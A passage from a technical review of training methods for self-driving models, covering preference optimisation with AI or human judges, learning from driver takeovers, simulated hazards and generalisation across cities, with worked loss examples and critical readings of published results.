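Each trajectory's old probability grows or shrinks with its reward, and *Z*(*o*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing *Z*(*o*) would mean summing over every possible trajectory, which is impractical. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

*r*(*o*, *y*) = β log(π′(*y* | *o*) / π₀(*y* | *o*)) + β log *Z*(*o*).

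Both trajectories in a pair belong to the same scene, so *Z*(*o*) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Now replace π′ with π, the model being trained. Let *m*⁺ be π(*y*⁺ | *o*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *o*), the factor by which training has changed the preferred trajectory's probability, and let *m*⁻ be the same factor for the rejected one. Making the judge's choices as probable as possible then means minimising

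loss = −log σ(β log *m*⁺ − β log *m*⁻).

Suppose the car is behind a cyclist on a narrow street. In the preferred trajectory, the car waits for room to overtake, and in the rejected one, it squeezes past. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, and β is 0.5. Real trajectories have much smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.

| State of the model | Waits | Squeezes past | σ | Loss |
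|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After moving towards the preference | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| After moving the wrong way | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| After both become less likely | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

In the second row, waiting has become twice as likely (*m*⁺ = 2) and squeezing past has become half as likely (*m*⁻ = 0.5). The logarithms of *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ are 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of 1.39. Multiplying by β gives 0.69, and σ(0.69) is 0.67, so the loss is −log 0.67, or 0.41.

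The strength of the next correction is proportional to 1 − σ, which is 0.5 for every pair before training, 0.33 in the second row and 0.67 in the third. The pairs on which the model has moved the wrong way therefore have the most influence.

The last row has the same loss as the second, although the car is now less likely to wait than before training. The loss requires only that the rejected trajectory become less likely relative to the preferred one. The lost probability has gone to trajectories that nobody compared, which may be better or worse than either.

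### Letting Gemini choose the pairs

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues created pairs without annotators by sampling 12 trajectories per scene from the starting model and asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the best. Gemini received a wide view stitched from three front cameras, four earlier views at one-second intervals, the car's speed and its route. It also received 12 overhead drawings, each showing one trajectory among the lanes and other road users. The researchers prompted Gemini to work through the scene, the important objects, their likely movements and the risks before choosing.

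Pairing the chosen trajectory with each of the others gave 11 pairs per scene. All 11 depend on a single choice, so if that choice is bad, every pair marks the same bad trajectory as preferred. The pairs also don't rank the rejected trajectories against each other, so training penalizes the second-best candidate along with the worst.

A direct check of Gemini's judgement was only mildly encouraging. Its choices had an average Rater Feedback Score of 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the trajectories that the starting model considered most likely. Always choosing the central candidate would have scored 7.29. Gemini's choices were closer to the top-rated trajectory, at 2.95 metres on average against 3.19, but the team points out that the score does not reflect such improvements inside a trust region.

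The team then compared several ways of training the model.

| Training | Score, central candidate | Score, average of 12 | Distance from top-rated trajectory (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.29 | 7.08 | 3.11 |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 7.37 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 7.86 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 7.98 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 8.07 | 2.88 |

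*VL-DPO* reports an 11.94 per cent improvement, from 7.29 to 8.16. Nearly two-thirds of that rise came from imitating trajectories that people had rated. Training on Gemini's preference pairs added 0.32 points to the central candidate's score and 0.21 to the average.

Training on Gemini's pairs alone raised the score slightly but moved the plans 0.68 metres further from the top-rated trajectory. This may be because the loss does not prevent the preferred trajectory from becoming less probable, as the last row of the cyclist example shows. Imitation directly raises the probability of one good trajectory. The team did not test this explanation.

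Training on Gemini's pairs produced a higher score than training on human pairs, though human pairs brought the plans closer to the top-rated trajectory. The higher score doesn't show that Gemini is the better judge, because the two sets of pairs differed in number and source. People rated three trajectories per scene, enough for three pairs, while Gemini chose one of 12, which gave 11. Unlike the trajectories people rated, Gemini's candidates were sampled from the driving model being trained. A fair test would have people choose among the same 12 candidates.

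A simpler method is for Gemini to name a manoeuvre, such as "left lane change", as an extra input for the model. This scored 8.06, with a distance of 2.72 metres. However, the car would then need Gemini's answer while driving, whereas preference training needs it only beforehand. Using the named manoeuvre as an additional training target instead of an input did not improve the score.

All these results come from open-loop tests. In the team's illustration, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing in front of the car, and the preference-trained model moves on sooner than the other models. That may be better driving, but a test in which the pedestrian cannot hesitate or turn back gives little assurance that it is. The team also notes that the scores are not comparable with those on Waymo's leaderboard, because the model had proprietary inputs.

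Other researchers have run preference-trained models in closed loop. Yang and colleagues list DriveDPO, which builds its preference pairs from similarity to human driving and rule-based safety scores. It had a success rate of about 31 per cent in the Bench2Drive simulator, but that figure alone does not show how much preference training contributed.

### Measuring a model judge against people

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge for hard comparisons. They started from a rule-based score used in NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. The score adds up checks on matters such as collisions, progress and lane keeping, but it often penalised good human driving, such as leaving the lane briefly to pass a stopped vehicle or making slow progress for a good reason.

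The researchers collected 5,730 such pairs, each containing the recorded human drive and an alternative from a fixed library of trajectories. In some pairs, one trajectory stays in its lane and the other makes more progress. In the rest, the two differ only in progress.

One author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, after discarding pairs that were too ambiguous to decide. The team used two shortcuts to label the 4,564 training pairs. Where lane keeping conflicted with progress, they assumed that the human drive was better, which was true of 92 per cent of such pairs in the test set. GPT-5 labelled the rest, using instructions based on the author's guidelines, and its labels matched the author's on 82 per cent of the test set. If both rates hold for the training pairs, the author would have rejected about one training label in eight.

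DriveCritic is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It was trained first on 1,100 pairs for which GPT-5 had written reasoning that led to the given label, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. Its choices matched the author's on 76.0 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 55.2 per cent for GPT-5 without the detailed instructions and 41.4 per cent for the rule-based score.

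The author preferred the human drive in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so a rule that always picked it would have scored 78.2 per cent. That rule would be useless for comparing two plans from a model, and DriveCritic's input didn't label which trajectory was human. Still, DriveCritic's 76 per cent could reflect an ability to recognise human driving as much as an ability to judge driving quality.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later removed more of the ambiguous pairs, retested DriveCritic on the remaining 862, and reported a more favourable result. DriveCritic scored 76.3 per cent, while distance from the recorded drive, which should always favour the human trajectory, scored 70.5 per cent.

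Agreement with a single author is also a narrow standard. Song and colleagues did not measure whether other people would have made the same choices. They propose using DriveCritic to guide the training of driving models, but have not yet done so.

### Errors that a model judge can pass on

When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories, DriveCritic kept its choice in 81.8 per cent of pairs. In the rest, the label depended on which trajectory came first. Running DriveCritic on each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent answers would catch many of these errors, but would take twice as many runs.

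Errors of perception are harder to catch, because the judge makes them consistently. Sun, Xie and colleagues describe a scene in which DriveCritic missed a vehicle blocking the way ahead and wrongly classed both trajectories as keeping to their lane. It then selected the trajectory that people had rejected. Their own judge, DriveJudge, uses a vision-language model only to select the rules that matter in a scene, and ordinary software makes the measurements. It matched the human labels in 82.8 per cent of the 862 pairs.

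Sun, Xie and colleagues compared this design with a similar model that scored the driving directly. They tested both on a separate set of human drives that annotators had marked as reasonable or not. The model with the measuring software ranked a reasonable drive above an unreasonable one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model without it. They ran no closed-loop test either.

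A judge may also rely on what is usually sensible instead of on the scene itself. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) put yes-or-no driving questions to six open vision-language models, including the one Song and colleagues used to build DriveCritic. At junctions, that model correctly answered 87 per cent of questions about visible objects but only 57 per cent of those about hazards. A closer look at failures found models citing wet roads or blocked views that were not in the image. Some confidently recommended an action when given no image. The tests did not cover Gemini or DriveCritic's additional training, so they identify risks for such judges but do not measure how often these errors occur in them.

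If a judge consistently underestimates the room that a cyclist needs, its labels will favour close passes, and DPO will make those passes more likely. This would happen even if the driving model initially gave cyclists enough room, because every pair has the same weight when training begins, whichever trajectory the model rates as more probable. Adding more pairs from the same judge would reinforce the error. Within a geofence, the judge would also label scenes from the same streets and angles every day, and could repeat its error on each street. A second model might make the same error, so people would still need to check a sample of the labels, including cases where the judge's answers are consistent.

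### Human preferences tested on walking robots

A study of mobile robots rather than cars gives more direct evidence that human comparisons can improve behaviour. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible robot trajectories for the same camera image. Each of 187,920 scenes had four candidates. One was the path the robot took under a human operator, and two were copies of that path, one rotated to each side. For the fourth, annotators indicated whether the robot should have kept further left or right, and software generated a path on that side.

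Comparing every pair produced about 1.13 million labels. Two of the eight annotators were assigned to each scene, and they agreed 79.3 per cent of the time.

The researchers used the labels to train two versions of each navigation model. They trained one to imitate the trajectory that had won the most comparisons. For the other, they trained a separate reward model on the pairs and adjusted the navigation model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for departing far from the original model. The reward model chose the same trajectory as people in 83 per cent of comparisons from recordings not used to train it.

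As a control, the team fine-tuned each navigation model on the paths the robot had actually taken. The control and the imitation version used the same scenes and differed only in their training targets, so comparing them isolates the effect of human choice, which *VL-DPO* does not do. Across three navigation models, imitating the preferred trajectories reduced near-collisions in recorded scenes by an average of 50 per cent compared with the control, and the reward-based version reduced them by 53 per cent.

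The researchers then ran the models on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal while people walked towards it. The robot had no separate system for avoiding obstacles. Each version made 45 runs, 15 each in an open indoor space, a glass-walled corridor and a narrow passage between desks. The control reached the goal in 9 runs, the imitation version in 22 and the reward-based version in 25. Compared with the control, collisions and safety interventions fell by nearly half with the imitation version and by about four-fifths with the reward-based version.

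This was a closed-loop test and the differences are large, but there were only five runs for each combination of model, version and place. One of the three navigation models had more collisions and interventions in the corridor and between the desks after imitating the preferred trajectories. A walking robot also moves slowly and can usually stop at once, so the results do not show how a car would handle a junction.

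### Bad choices and hidden hazards

DPO uses only the difference between two rewards, so a choice between two excellent trajectories can have the same effect as a choice between two dangerous ones. For example, if both candidates pass a fallen cyclist at speed, one leaving 30 centimetres and the other 50, an annotator who has to choose will pick the wider gap, and training will then favour that trajectory over the other. The car should have stopped, but the annotator can't choose that option if the model never proposed it.

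Waymo's annotators make sure that at least one of the three trajectories they rate is appropriate. Seneviratne and colleagues let annotators mark both trajectories in a comparison as bad, and left those comparisons out of training. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues had Gemini choose the best of the driving model's 12 candidate trajectories, with no guarantee that any of them was good.

Leaving out bad pairs keeps the model from learning the wrong behavior, but it also removes scenes in which the model most needs help. To keep those scenes, someone has to add a better trajectory by drawing it, driving it or, as in *CHOP*, telling software which way to look for one. A driver's takeover also signals that the car's plan was unacceptable, but it does not provide a second trajectory to form a pair.

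Annotators may also mark down caution when a clip does not show the hazard that justifies it. At the junction where a hedge hides oncoming cyclists, most clips show an empty road, so an annotator comparing a brisk turn with one that creeps forward for a better view may reasonably mark the second as hesitant. Watching the rest of the recording helps only if a cyclist appears in it. Adding annotators does not help, because they all see the same empty road, and their agreement makes the label look more reliable than it is. The evidence has to come from other passes through the junction, including the occasional one on which a cyclist emerges from behind the hedge.

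## Learning from driver takeovers in three Chinese cities

Ren and colleagues wanted to learn more from takeovers than how the driver reacted, so they had software propose what the car should have done a few seconds earlier and choose among the proposals. They applied this to 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, without having anyone annotate trajectories. One of the study's corresponding authors lists an address at the carmaker Changan. The other, Chen Lv, also co-wrote *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Haohan Yang and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026). Ren and colleagues cite that paper for the idea that a deployed model's own driving can provide feedback for retraining it.

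The model in these vehicles has about 140 million parameters and takes seven camera views and lidar data as input. Ten times a second, it generates 32 possible trajectories for the next 6 seconds and ranks them, and the vehicle starts to follow the highest-ranked one. Navigation problems, such as failing to take a right turn, account for 35.8 per cent of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5 per cent and obstacles for 22.3 per cent. After discarding recordings with gaps, the researchers had about 4 million frames, or roughly 360 for each takeover.

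### Late takeovers and needless ones

In direct imitation, a frame 2 seconds before a takeover has a 6-second training target. The first 2 seconds are the driving that the driver objected to, and the last 4 are the driver's correction. A model that learns this target will also continue the same driving for 2 seconds before correcting itself. Every frame in the 6 seconds before a takeover has a mixed target, and an earlier response would have helped most in these frames.

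If a nervous driver brakes when the car has plenty of room to pass a parked van, the model learns by imitation to stop behind parked vans. The driver's action looks much the same in the log as one that prevented a crash, and Ren and colleagues do not estimate how many of their takeovers were unnecessary.

### Moving the correction earlier

The first step is to copy the driver's correction and start it 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds sooner. Let *p*(*u*) be the car's recorded position *u* seconds after the current frame, and let Δ be the shift. The shifted trajectory puts the car at

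*p*(*u* + Δ) − *p*(Δ)

after *u* seconds. In other words, the software takes the part of the recording that begins Δ seconds later and slides it back to where the car is now.

One of the study's examples is a sanitation worker who walks into the car's path. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the worker is 32 metres ahead. After 2 seconds, the driver takes over and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car covers 20 metres at full speed and 10 while braking, and stops 2 metres short of the worker. Shifting the driver's correction 1.5 seconds earlier makes the car start braking after half a second and stop 17 metres short. The shift changes when the correction begins but not how hard the car brakes.

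A large shift can produce a trajectory that the car cannot follow. With a shift of 2.5 seconds, the copied piece begins at the point where the driver had slowed to 7.5 metres per second, and it ends less than 6 metres further on. A car still moving at 10 metres per second would have to brake almost twice as hard as the driver did to stop in that distance. Ren and colleagues discard a shifted trajectory only if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, so they would keep this one. In two of their four illustrated scenes, some shifted trajectories left the drivable area.

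The second step supplies alternatives for such cases and for needless takeovers. The software makes three copies of each of the model's 32 plans and stretches or shrinks each copy by two random factors, one lengthwise and one sideways. For example, a lengthwise factor of 0.7 shortens a 60-metre plan to 42 metres. The 32 plans, their 96 copies and the five shifted corrections make 133 alternatives to the recorded trajectory.

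### Scoring the alternatives

A second network, the scorer, takes the driving model's internal representation of the scene and scores every trajectory. Let *s*₀ be the score of the recorded trajectory and *s*₁ to *s*₁₃₃ the scores of the alternatives. Training minimises the sum of two losses.

The first rewards the scorer for picking the alternative that lies closest to the recorded drive. If that is alternative *k*, then

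matching loss = −λ log(e^(*s*ₖ) / (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*₁₃₃))).

The weight λ is 1 for ordinary driving and for the driver's own driving after a takeover. It is 0.1 for the 6 seconds before a takeover, because the driving recorded then may be a poor example.

The second loss applies only to those 6 seconds, and it pushes the recorded trajectory's score below a kind of average of the others:

preference loss = log(1 + e^(*s*₀ − *m*)), where *m* = log((e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*₁₃₃)) / 133).

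This is unpaired preference learning. The takeover marks one trajectory as undesirable, and the loss does not specify a better one, whereas direct preference optimisation needs a preferred and a rejected trajectory for each scene. Ren and colleagues avoided pairs because the car never carried out its rejected plans in full, so nobody knows how they would have ended.

The scorer therefore has to learn what good driving looks like mainly from other frames. If the recordings show cars slowing early for people near the kerb, it can give early braking a high score in the scene with the sanitation worker. These other frames include the model's own driving whenever nobody intervened, so the driver's inaction counts as approval, even if the driver was looking elsewhere. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *Learning from Interventions* that a decision not to step in carries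 information. In their experiments, a learner learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

The scene with the worker shows how the two losses combine. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only three alternatives.

| Trajectory | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: brake after 2 seconds | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Brake after 1.5 seconds | 1.0 | 0.8 |
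| Brake after 0.5 seconds | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Drive on | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| *Preference loss* | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| *Matching loss, with λ = 0.1* | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Early in training, *m* is 0.31, so the recorded trajectory scores 0.69 above it and the preference loss is log(1 + e^0.69), or 1.10. Later, the recorded trajectory scores well below the alternatives, and the preference loss is small. The matching loss has risen because the scorer no longer favours the alternative nearest to the recording, but this loss has a low weight, so the rise matters little.

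### Replacing targets and retraining the model

Ren and colleagues then replace a training target only if its frame falls within the 6 seconds before a takeover and the best alternative scores more than 0.1 above the recorded trajectory. In the example, braking after half a second scores 2.5 above the recorded trajectory, so it becomes the new target. In a sample of ten training batches, the rule replaced 34 per cent of the targets in the 6-second window. If the logs contain ten frames a second, the replaced targets make up about 6 per cent of all targets.

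The last step retrains the parts of the driving model that propose and rank the 32 trajectories. In each frame, training moves the proposal nearest to the target closer to it and teaches the ranking part to choose that proposal. Everything else stays frozen, and the scorer never runs in the car, so the update adds no computation on the road. Freezing most of the network also reduces the risk of forgetting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in vision-language models that lose general knowledge when developers fine-tune them on driving. However, this kind of retraining is unlikely to help if the frozen layers miss the sanitation worker altogether.

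### Results on reconstructed takeovers

For a closed-loop test, Ren and colleagues rebuilt 596 scenes from takeover logs kept out of training. The simulator renders new camera images and lidar points as the car moves, while other traffic repeats its recorded movements. Hardware problems spoiled nine scenes, which left 587 for the main comparison. The published percentages convert exactly to whole numbers of scenes.

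| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 (86.9%) | 208 (84.9%) | 227 (92.7%) |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 (61.4%) | 45 (78.9%) | 47 (82.5%) |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 (40.8%) | 19 (38.8%) | 25 (51.0%) |
| Junction | 189 | 128 (67.7%) | 140 (74.1%) | 146 (77.2%) |
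| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 (42.6%) | 30 (63.8%) | 34 (72.3%) |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Direct imitation recovered 26 scenes overall but did worse than the deployed model on cut-ins and on passing an obstacle. A cut-in leaves little time to react, so late responses in the training targets should be especially harmful there, and the full method passed 19 more cut-in scenes than direct imitation. The full method also beat four other ways of using the same data. The best of these, which trained the planning part directly to get higher marks from the scorer, passed 77.3 per cent of scenes. The model trained on targets adjusted by a conventional trajectory optimiser passed 71.9 per cent, and passed 13 fewer cut-in scenes than the deployed model.

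With 587 scenes, each overall rate has a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points. If the models' results are treated as independent, the full method's lead of 10.7 points over the deployed model has a 95 per cent interval from 5.9 to 15.6, and its lead of 6.3 points over direct imitation has one from 1.6 to 11.0. Direct imitation's lead of 4.4 points over the deployed model could be zero, since its interval is from −0.6 to 9.5. All the models drove the same scenes, which would normally narrow these intervals. Calculating by how much requires knowing how often two models had different outcomes on the same scene, and the paper gives only totals.

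The two regressions under direct imitation do not establish that copying takeovers teaches late reactions, though the idea is plausible. Passing an obstacle got worse by only one scene, and cut-ins by five. Even if direct imitation lost exactly five cut-in scenes and gained none, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The full method's improvement on unprotected left turns, from 20 to 34 of 47, is much harder to attribute to chance.

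The intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of settings. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5, the method passed 75.9 per cent of scenes, barely more than direct imitation. It passed 73.2 per cent without the random copies of the model's plans, and 78.6 per cent with five copies of each plan instead of three. Drivers may have been 2 seconds late in many scenes, which would make the longer shifts essential. But Ren and colleagues report every setting on essentially the same benchmark and describe no separate scenes for choosing between them, so the best combination may lead partly because it happens to fit these scenes.

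Restricting the replacements to the 6-second window and the score margin made less difference. The success rate was 81.4 per cent with both limits. It was 79.4 per cent, or 12 scenes fewer, when the researchers dropped them and replaced a target whenever an alternative scored higher during autonomous driving.

### Limits of the takeover test

The deployed model passed 71 per cent of scenes that came from takeover logs, but this doesn't show that most of the takeovers were needless. The automatic checks that Ren and colleagues list cover valid output and collisions with moving objects, fixed obstacles and kerbs. The list doesn't include progress or following the route, so a car that misses its right turn may pass. Navigation was the largest cause of takeovers, and the success rate gives little evidence of whether the update fixed it.

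Another problem is that replayed traffic does not react to the updated model. The other driver may have braked or moved aside in the original drive because of what the test car did, and will do the same in the simulator even if the updated model acts differently. A model that brakes earlier for a cut-in may also be hit from behind by a recorded car that would have slowed in reality. Ren and colleagues did not compare the old and new models on the road, where these effects would disappear.

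They tested the scorer separately on 15,202 frames of expert driving. Its chosen trajectories lay 1.56 metres from the expert's on average over 6 seconds, compared with 1.75 metres for a scorer trained with the matching loss alone. Those drives contained no takeovers, so the result shows that the scorer can recognise ordinary good driving, but not whether it picks the right correction before a takeover. Nobody annotated trajectories, so there was no human judgement to compare those corrections with. As a modest check, annotators could be shown a few hundred of the replaced targets beside the originals.

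Ren and colleagues also don't say whether the training and test scenes come from different places. Test logs "held out" of training could still come from the same three cities, or from the same junctions on another day. That would be a reasonable test for a taxi service that stays inside its geofence, but it would give little evidence of how well the model would drive in a fourth city. They could test how well it transfers to a new city with the logs they already have, by retraining on two of the cities and testing on the third.

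### Practising on generated hazards

Failures on the road can also be starting points for simulated practice. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, set out to improve a driving policy after a single takeover, partly because hand-written fixes can conflict with the car's other functions. *CoReVLA* (2025) describes a system that collects the takeovers themselves in an immersive simulator, so that no one is injured if a driver reacts late.

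*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures in simulation instead of using takeovers. It runs a trained model through recorded scenes and flags those in which the model's plan hits something or leaves the road. It rebuilds each flagged scene in three dimensions, and a separate model generates new behaviour for the surrounding traffic, so one recorded cut-in can become hundreds of variations. The driving model is then trained on these variations by reinforcement learning, with a reward that covers safety, comfort and progress and a penalty for moving far from the original model. This method can check far more driving than people could supervise, but it finds only the failures that its simulator can detect. A takeover can also reveal a missed turn or a manoeuvre that frightened the passenger.

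On a public benchmark of 288 difficult 4-second scenes, the model's pass rate rose from 73.7 to 88.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning on fixed recordings of rare failures barely changed the pass rate, and the same training on common driving lowered it to 69.6 per cent. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* treats such declines as a safety concern and presents a method meant to guarantee that further training never makes a policy worse.

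In another comparison, training on synthetic replays of rare scenes raised the pass rate to 87.2 per cent, close to the full method's, but lowered the score for progress along the route from 46.7 to 32.5. The full method scored 47.7 for progress. Judged by collisions alone, the two models would look nearly equal, although one drove much more timidly. In the takeover study, Ren and colleagues publish no measure of progress that could rule out a similar change in their model.

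Li and colleagues also found that a model trained on about 50,000 scenes and then on generated hazards did better than one trained on twice as many ordinary scenes. They estimated that the extra training is equivalent to 10 or 14 times as much data, but they got these figures by extending the trend line beyond the amounts they tested.

### The road test in Shanghai

Li and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei, applied the method to the company's driver-assistance system. The base model had already trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving from over 100 cities. For the extra training, the team mixed one million generated clips with five million clips of common driving.

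In simulations run on the vehicle's own computer, cut-in collisions fell by 45.5 per cent across 643 rare cut-in scenes. In another set of 1,206 rare scenes, collisions at junctions fell by 24.1 per cent and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8 per cent. In 10,986 common scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 per cent. These averages are encouraging, but the model could still have got worse at one type of manoeuvre.

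The team then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. They covered a route of mostly urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a route through town and residential streets once at night. The retrained model needed no interventions, while the base model needed one, when it tried to accelerate as another car began to merge into its lane. The other driver had to abandon the merge.

This is a useful illustration of what the training was meant to change, but one intervention is almost no evidence of how often either model fails. If both models were equally safe and drove the same distance, a single intervention would occur with the base model half the time. If the base model's true rate were one intervention per 200 kilometres, an unchanged copy would drive another 200 kilometres without one about 37 per cent of the time. Detecting even a halving of that rate would take thousands of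 kilometres with each model.

Both studies describe a single round of retraining. When Li and colleagues tried several rounds on their smaller research model, which has 58 million parameters, its driving tended to become unstable. They suspect that it lacked the capacity to learn new corrections without disturbing old ones, and leave open whether a larger model would avoid this problem.

They also could not rule out that the base model had trained on recordings from the Shanghai test routes, because checking 80,000 hours of driving for overlap was impractical. They argue that the cut-in was still a new situation, since no recording could have contained that exact encounter. But the model may have already seen the roads, so the drive does not separate skill at handling a merging car from familiarity with the streets.

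## Models trained on one route or in one city

A city bus repeats the same few kilometres all day, so its service area is about as small as a driving model's can be. Human corrections should therefore improve the model quickly. But the model can also improve by learning those particular streets, without getting better at the same manoeuvres elsewhere.

### Takeovers on bus routes

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a retraining loop for autonomous buses that still carry a safety driver. Takeovers cluster at a few places on the routes, such as unprotected left turns and busy merges. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese vehicle maker Dongfeng, attribute many of these takeovers to planning rather than perception, because engineers can tune the maps and object detection to a fixed route in advance.

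The driving model plans from the detections of separate perception software, so it is not end-to-end. It first learned by imitation from about one million samples of nuPlan, a public dataset of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Many takeovers on the bus routes were not caused by poor planning, so the team replayed the takeovers in simulation and kept only the 756 cases in which the original model consistently failed.

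Software then creates variants of the moments before each takeover. For a good variant, it slightly changes the bus's position, heading or speed, and a safety checker confirms that the bus can still avoid a collision and stay on the road. The software may also remove road users who do not affect the bus. For a bad variant, it puts a slow or braking vehicle in front of the bus, removes vehicles the bus has to respond to, such as the one ahead, or pushes the bus towards a collision.

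Contrastive learning trains the model to represent the original scene and its good variant as similar, and the bad variant as different. Let *s*⁺ be the similarity between the model's internal representations of the original and the good variant, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let *s*⁻ be the same for the bad variant. The loss is

−log(e^(*s*⁺/τ) / (e^(*s*⁺/τ) + e^(*s*⁻/τ))).

The setting τ determines how much small differences count. If τ is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the bad variant's similarity from 0.8 to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

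This loss has the same form as the one in direct preference optimisation, but it compares scenes instead of trajectories. It teaches the model that two scenes differ but not what to do in either, so the model also imitates the safety driver's correction in the original scene and the good variants. It doesn't do so in the bad variants, where the correction may no longer make sense. A third loss keeps the new model close to the previous one.

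People trigger this process by taking over, and their corrections provide the target, but fixed rules, rather than people, determine which variants are good or bad. An annotator might disagree with some of these rules, since a scene does not necessarily become dangerous when the vehicle ahead disappears.

### The gain over direct retraining

The team tested four models in closed loop on its own simulator, using more than 2,500 scenarios from past takeovers. The overall score follows nuPlan's method, which combines safety, comfort and progress.

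| Model | Overall | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.56 | 42.87 | 41.08 | 61.28 |
| Retrained directly on takeovers | 51.53 | 60.04 | 44.50 | 60.88 |
| Retrained with good variants | 51.23 | 60.72 | 37.74 | 61.00 |
| Full method | 69.66 | 85.67 | 75.42 | 58.70 |

The abstract of *DTCCL* reports a 48.6 per cent improvement over direct retraining, but the results section describes that figure as the improvement over the original model. The published scores show a gain of 35 per cent over direct retraining and 56 per cent over the original model, which matches neither description.

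The gain is large on either comparison, though little of it comes from avoiding collisions. The collision score rose from 94.6 to 96.5, while the scores for time to collision and progress each rose by more than 30 points. Adding good variants without the contrastive loss did not help. The model trained this way kept to the drivable area less often than the directly retrained one, scoring 92.2 against 99.2.

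Yang, Zhou and colleagues do not give the number of routes or buses, or say whether the 2,500 test scenarios include the 756 training cases. If all of them are included, the model has already seen about 30 per cent of the test. Even if the two sets are separate, a training case and a test case could come from takeovers a week apart at the same merge, with the same road layout. The team reports no test on an unfamiliar route and no takeover rates before and after the update, so the result shows that the model improved on known trouble spots in simulation, but not what it learned.

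### Lyft's route in Palo Alto

*One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that Lyft collected on a single 6.8-mile route between a railway station and an office in Palo Alto, California. Twenty autonomous vehicles recorded 1,118 hours of driving over four months. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that would be about 2,500 one-way trips. The dataset contains the movements of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and Houston and colleagues found that having this much data greatly improved performance on tasks such as predicting those movements. The project did not involve people correcting a driving model.

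A later Lyft study, *What data do we need for training an AV motion planner?* (2021), tested whether training data had to come from vehicles with expensive sensors. The researchers concluded that quantity mattered more than quality, because a planner trained on ten times as much lower-quality data made fewer errors than one trained on data from the expensive sensors. Combining the two sources worked better still.

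More recent work suggests that the number of places matters too. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained models to predict how driving scenes would develop, then tested them on scenes from Miami and Austin using a "surprise" score, where lower means better prediction. A model trained on 63,000 scenes from two datasets averaged 0.228, while one trained on 200,000 scenes from only one of those datasets, the one that also supplied the test scenes, scored 0.264. The more varied training data therefore gave better predictions than the larger set, but Jaiswal didn't test planning, so this is only indirect evidence about how well a car would drive.

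### From Boston to Singapore

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a planner by imitation on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston and tested it in closed loop in Singapore. This is a demanding change because traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore. The planner reached its destination in 42 per cent of scenes, compared with 55 per cent for the same planner trained on 3,200 scenes from Singapore. Changing city therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and much of the remaining failure probably came from imitating so few examples.

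The planner received the positions of vehicles and road edges directly, so differences in cameras or in the city's appearance cannot explain the loss in performance. It left the road in 36 per cent of scenes, ran out of time without mishap in 20.5 per cent, and collided in only 3.9 per cent. In the opposite direction, one planner trained in Singapore kept to the left on a Boston street and caused a head-on collision. Road layout and driving side are therefore clear causes. Local habits, such as when drivers give way out of courtesy, are harder to isolate.

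End-to-end models also lose accuracy in a new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests SparseDrive, a camera-based model trained on the Boston part of nuScenes, another public dataset. Its plans were an average of 0.61 metres from the recorded drives in Boston, and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore. The experiment had no model trained in Singapore for comparison, so some of the increase could be because those districts are harder. *CityGen* (2026) makes a better comparison by testing two models on the same Boston scenes, one trained only in Singapore and the other trained in both cities.

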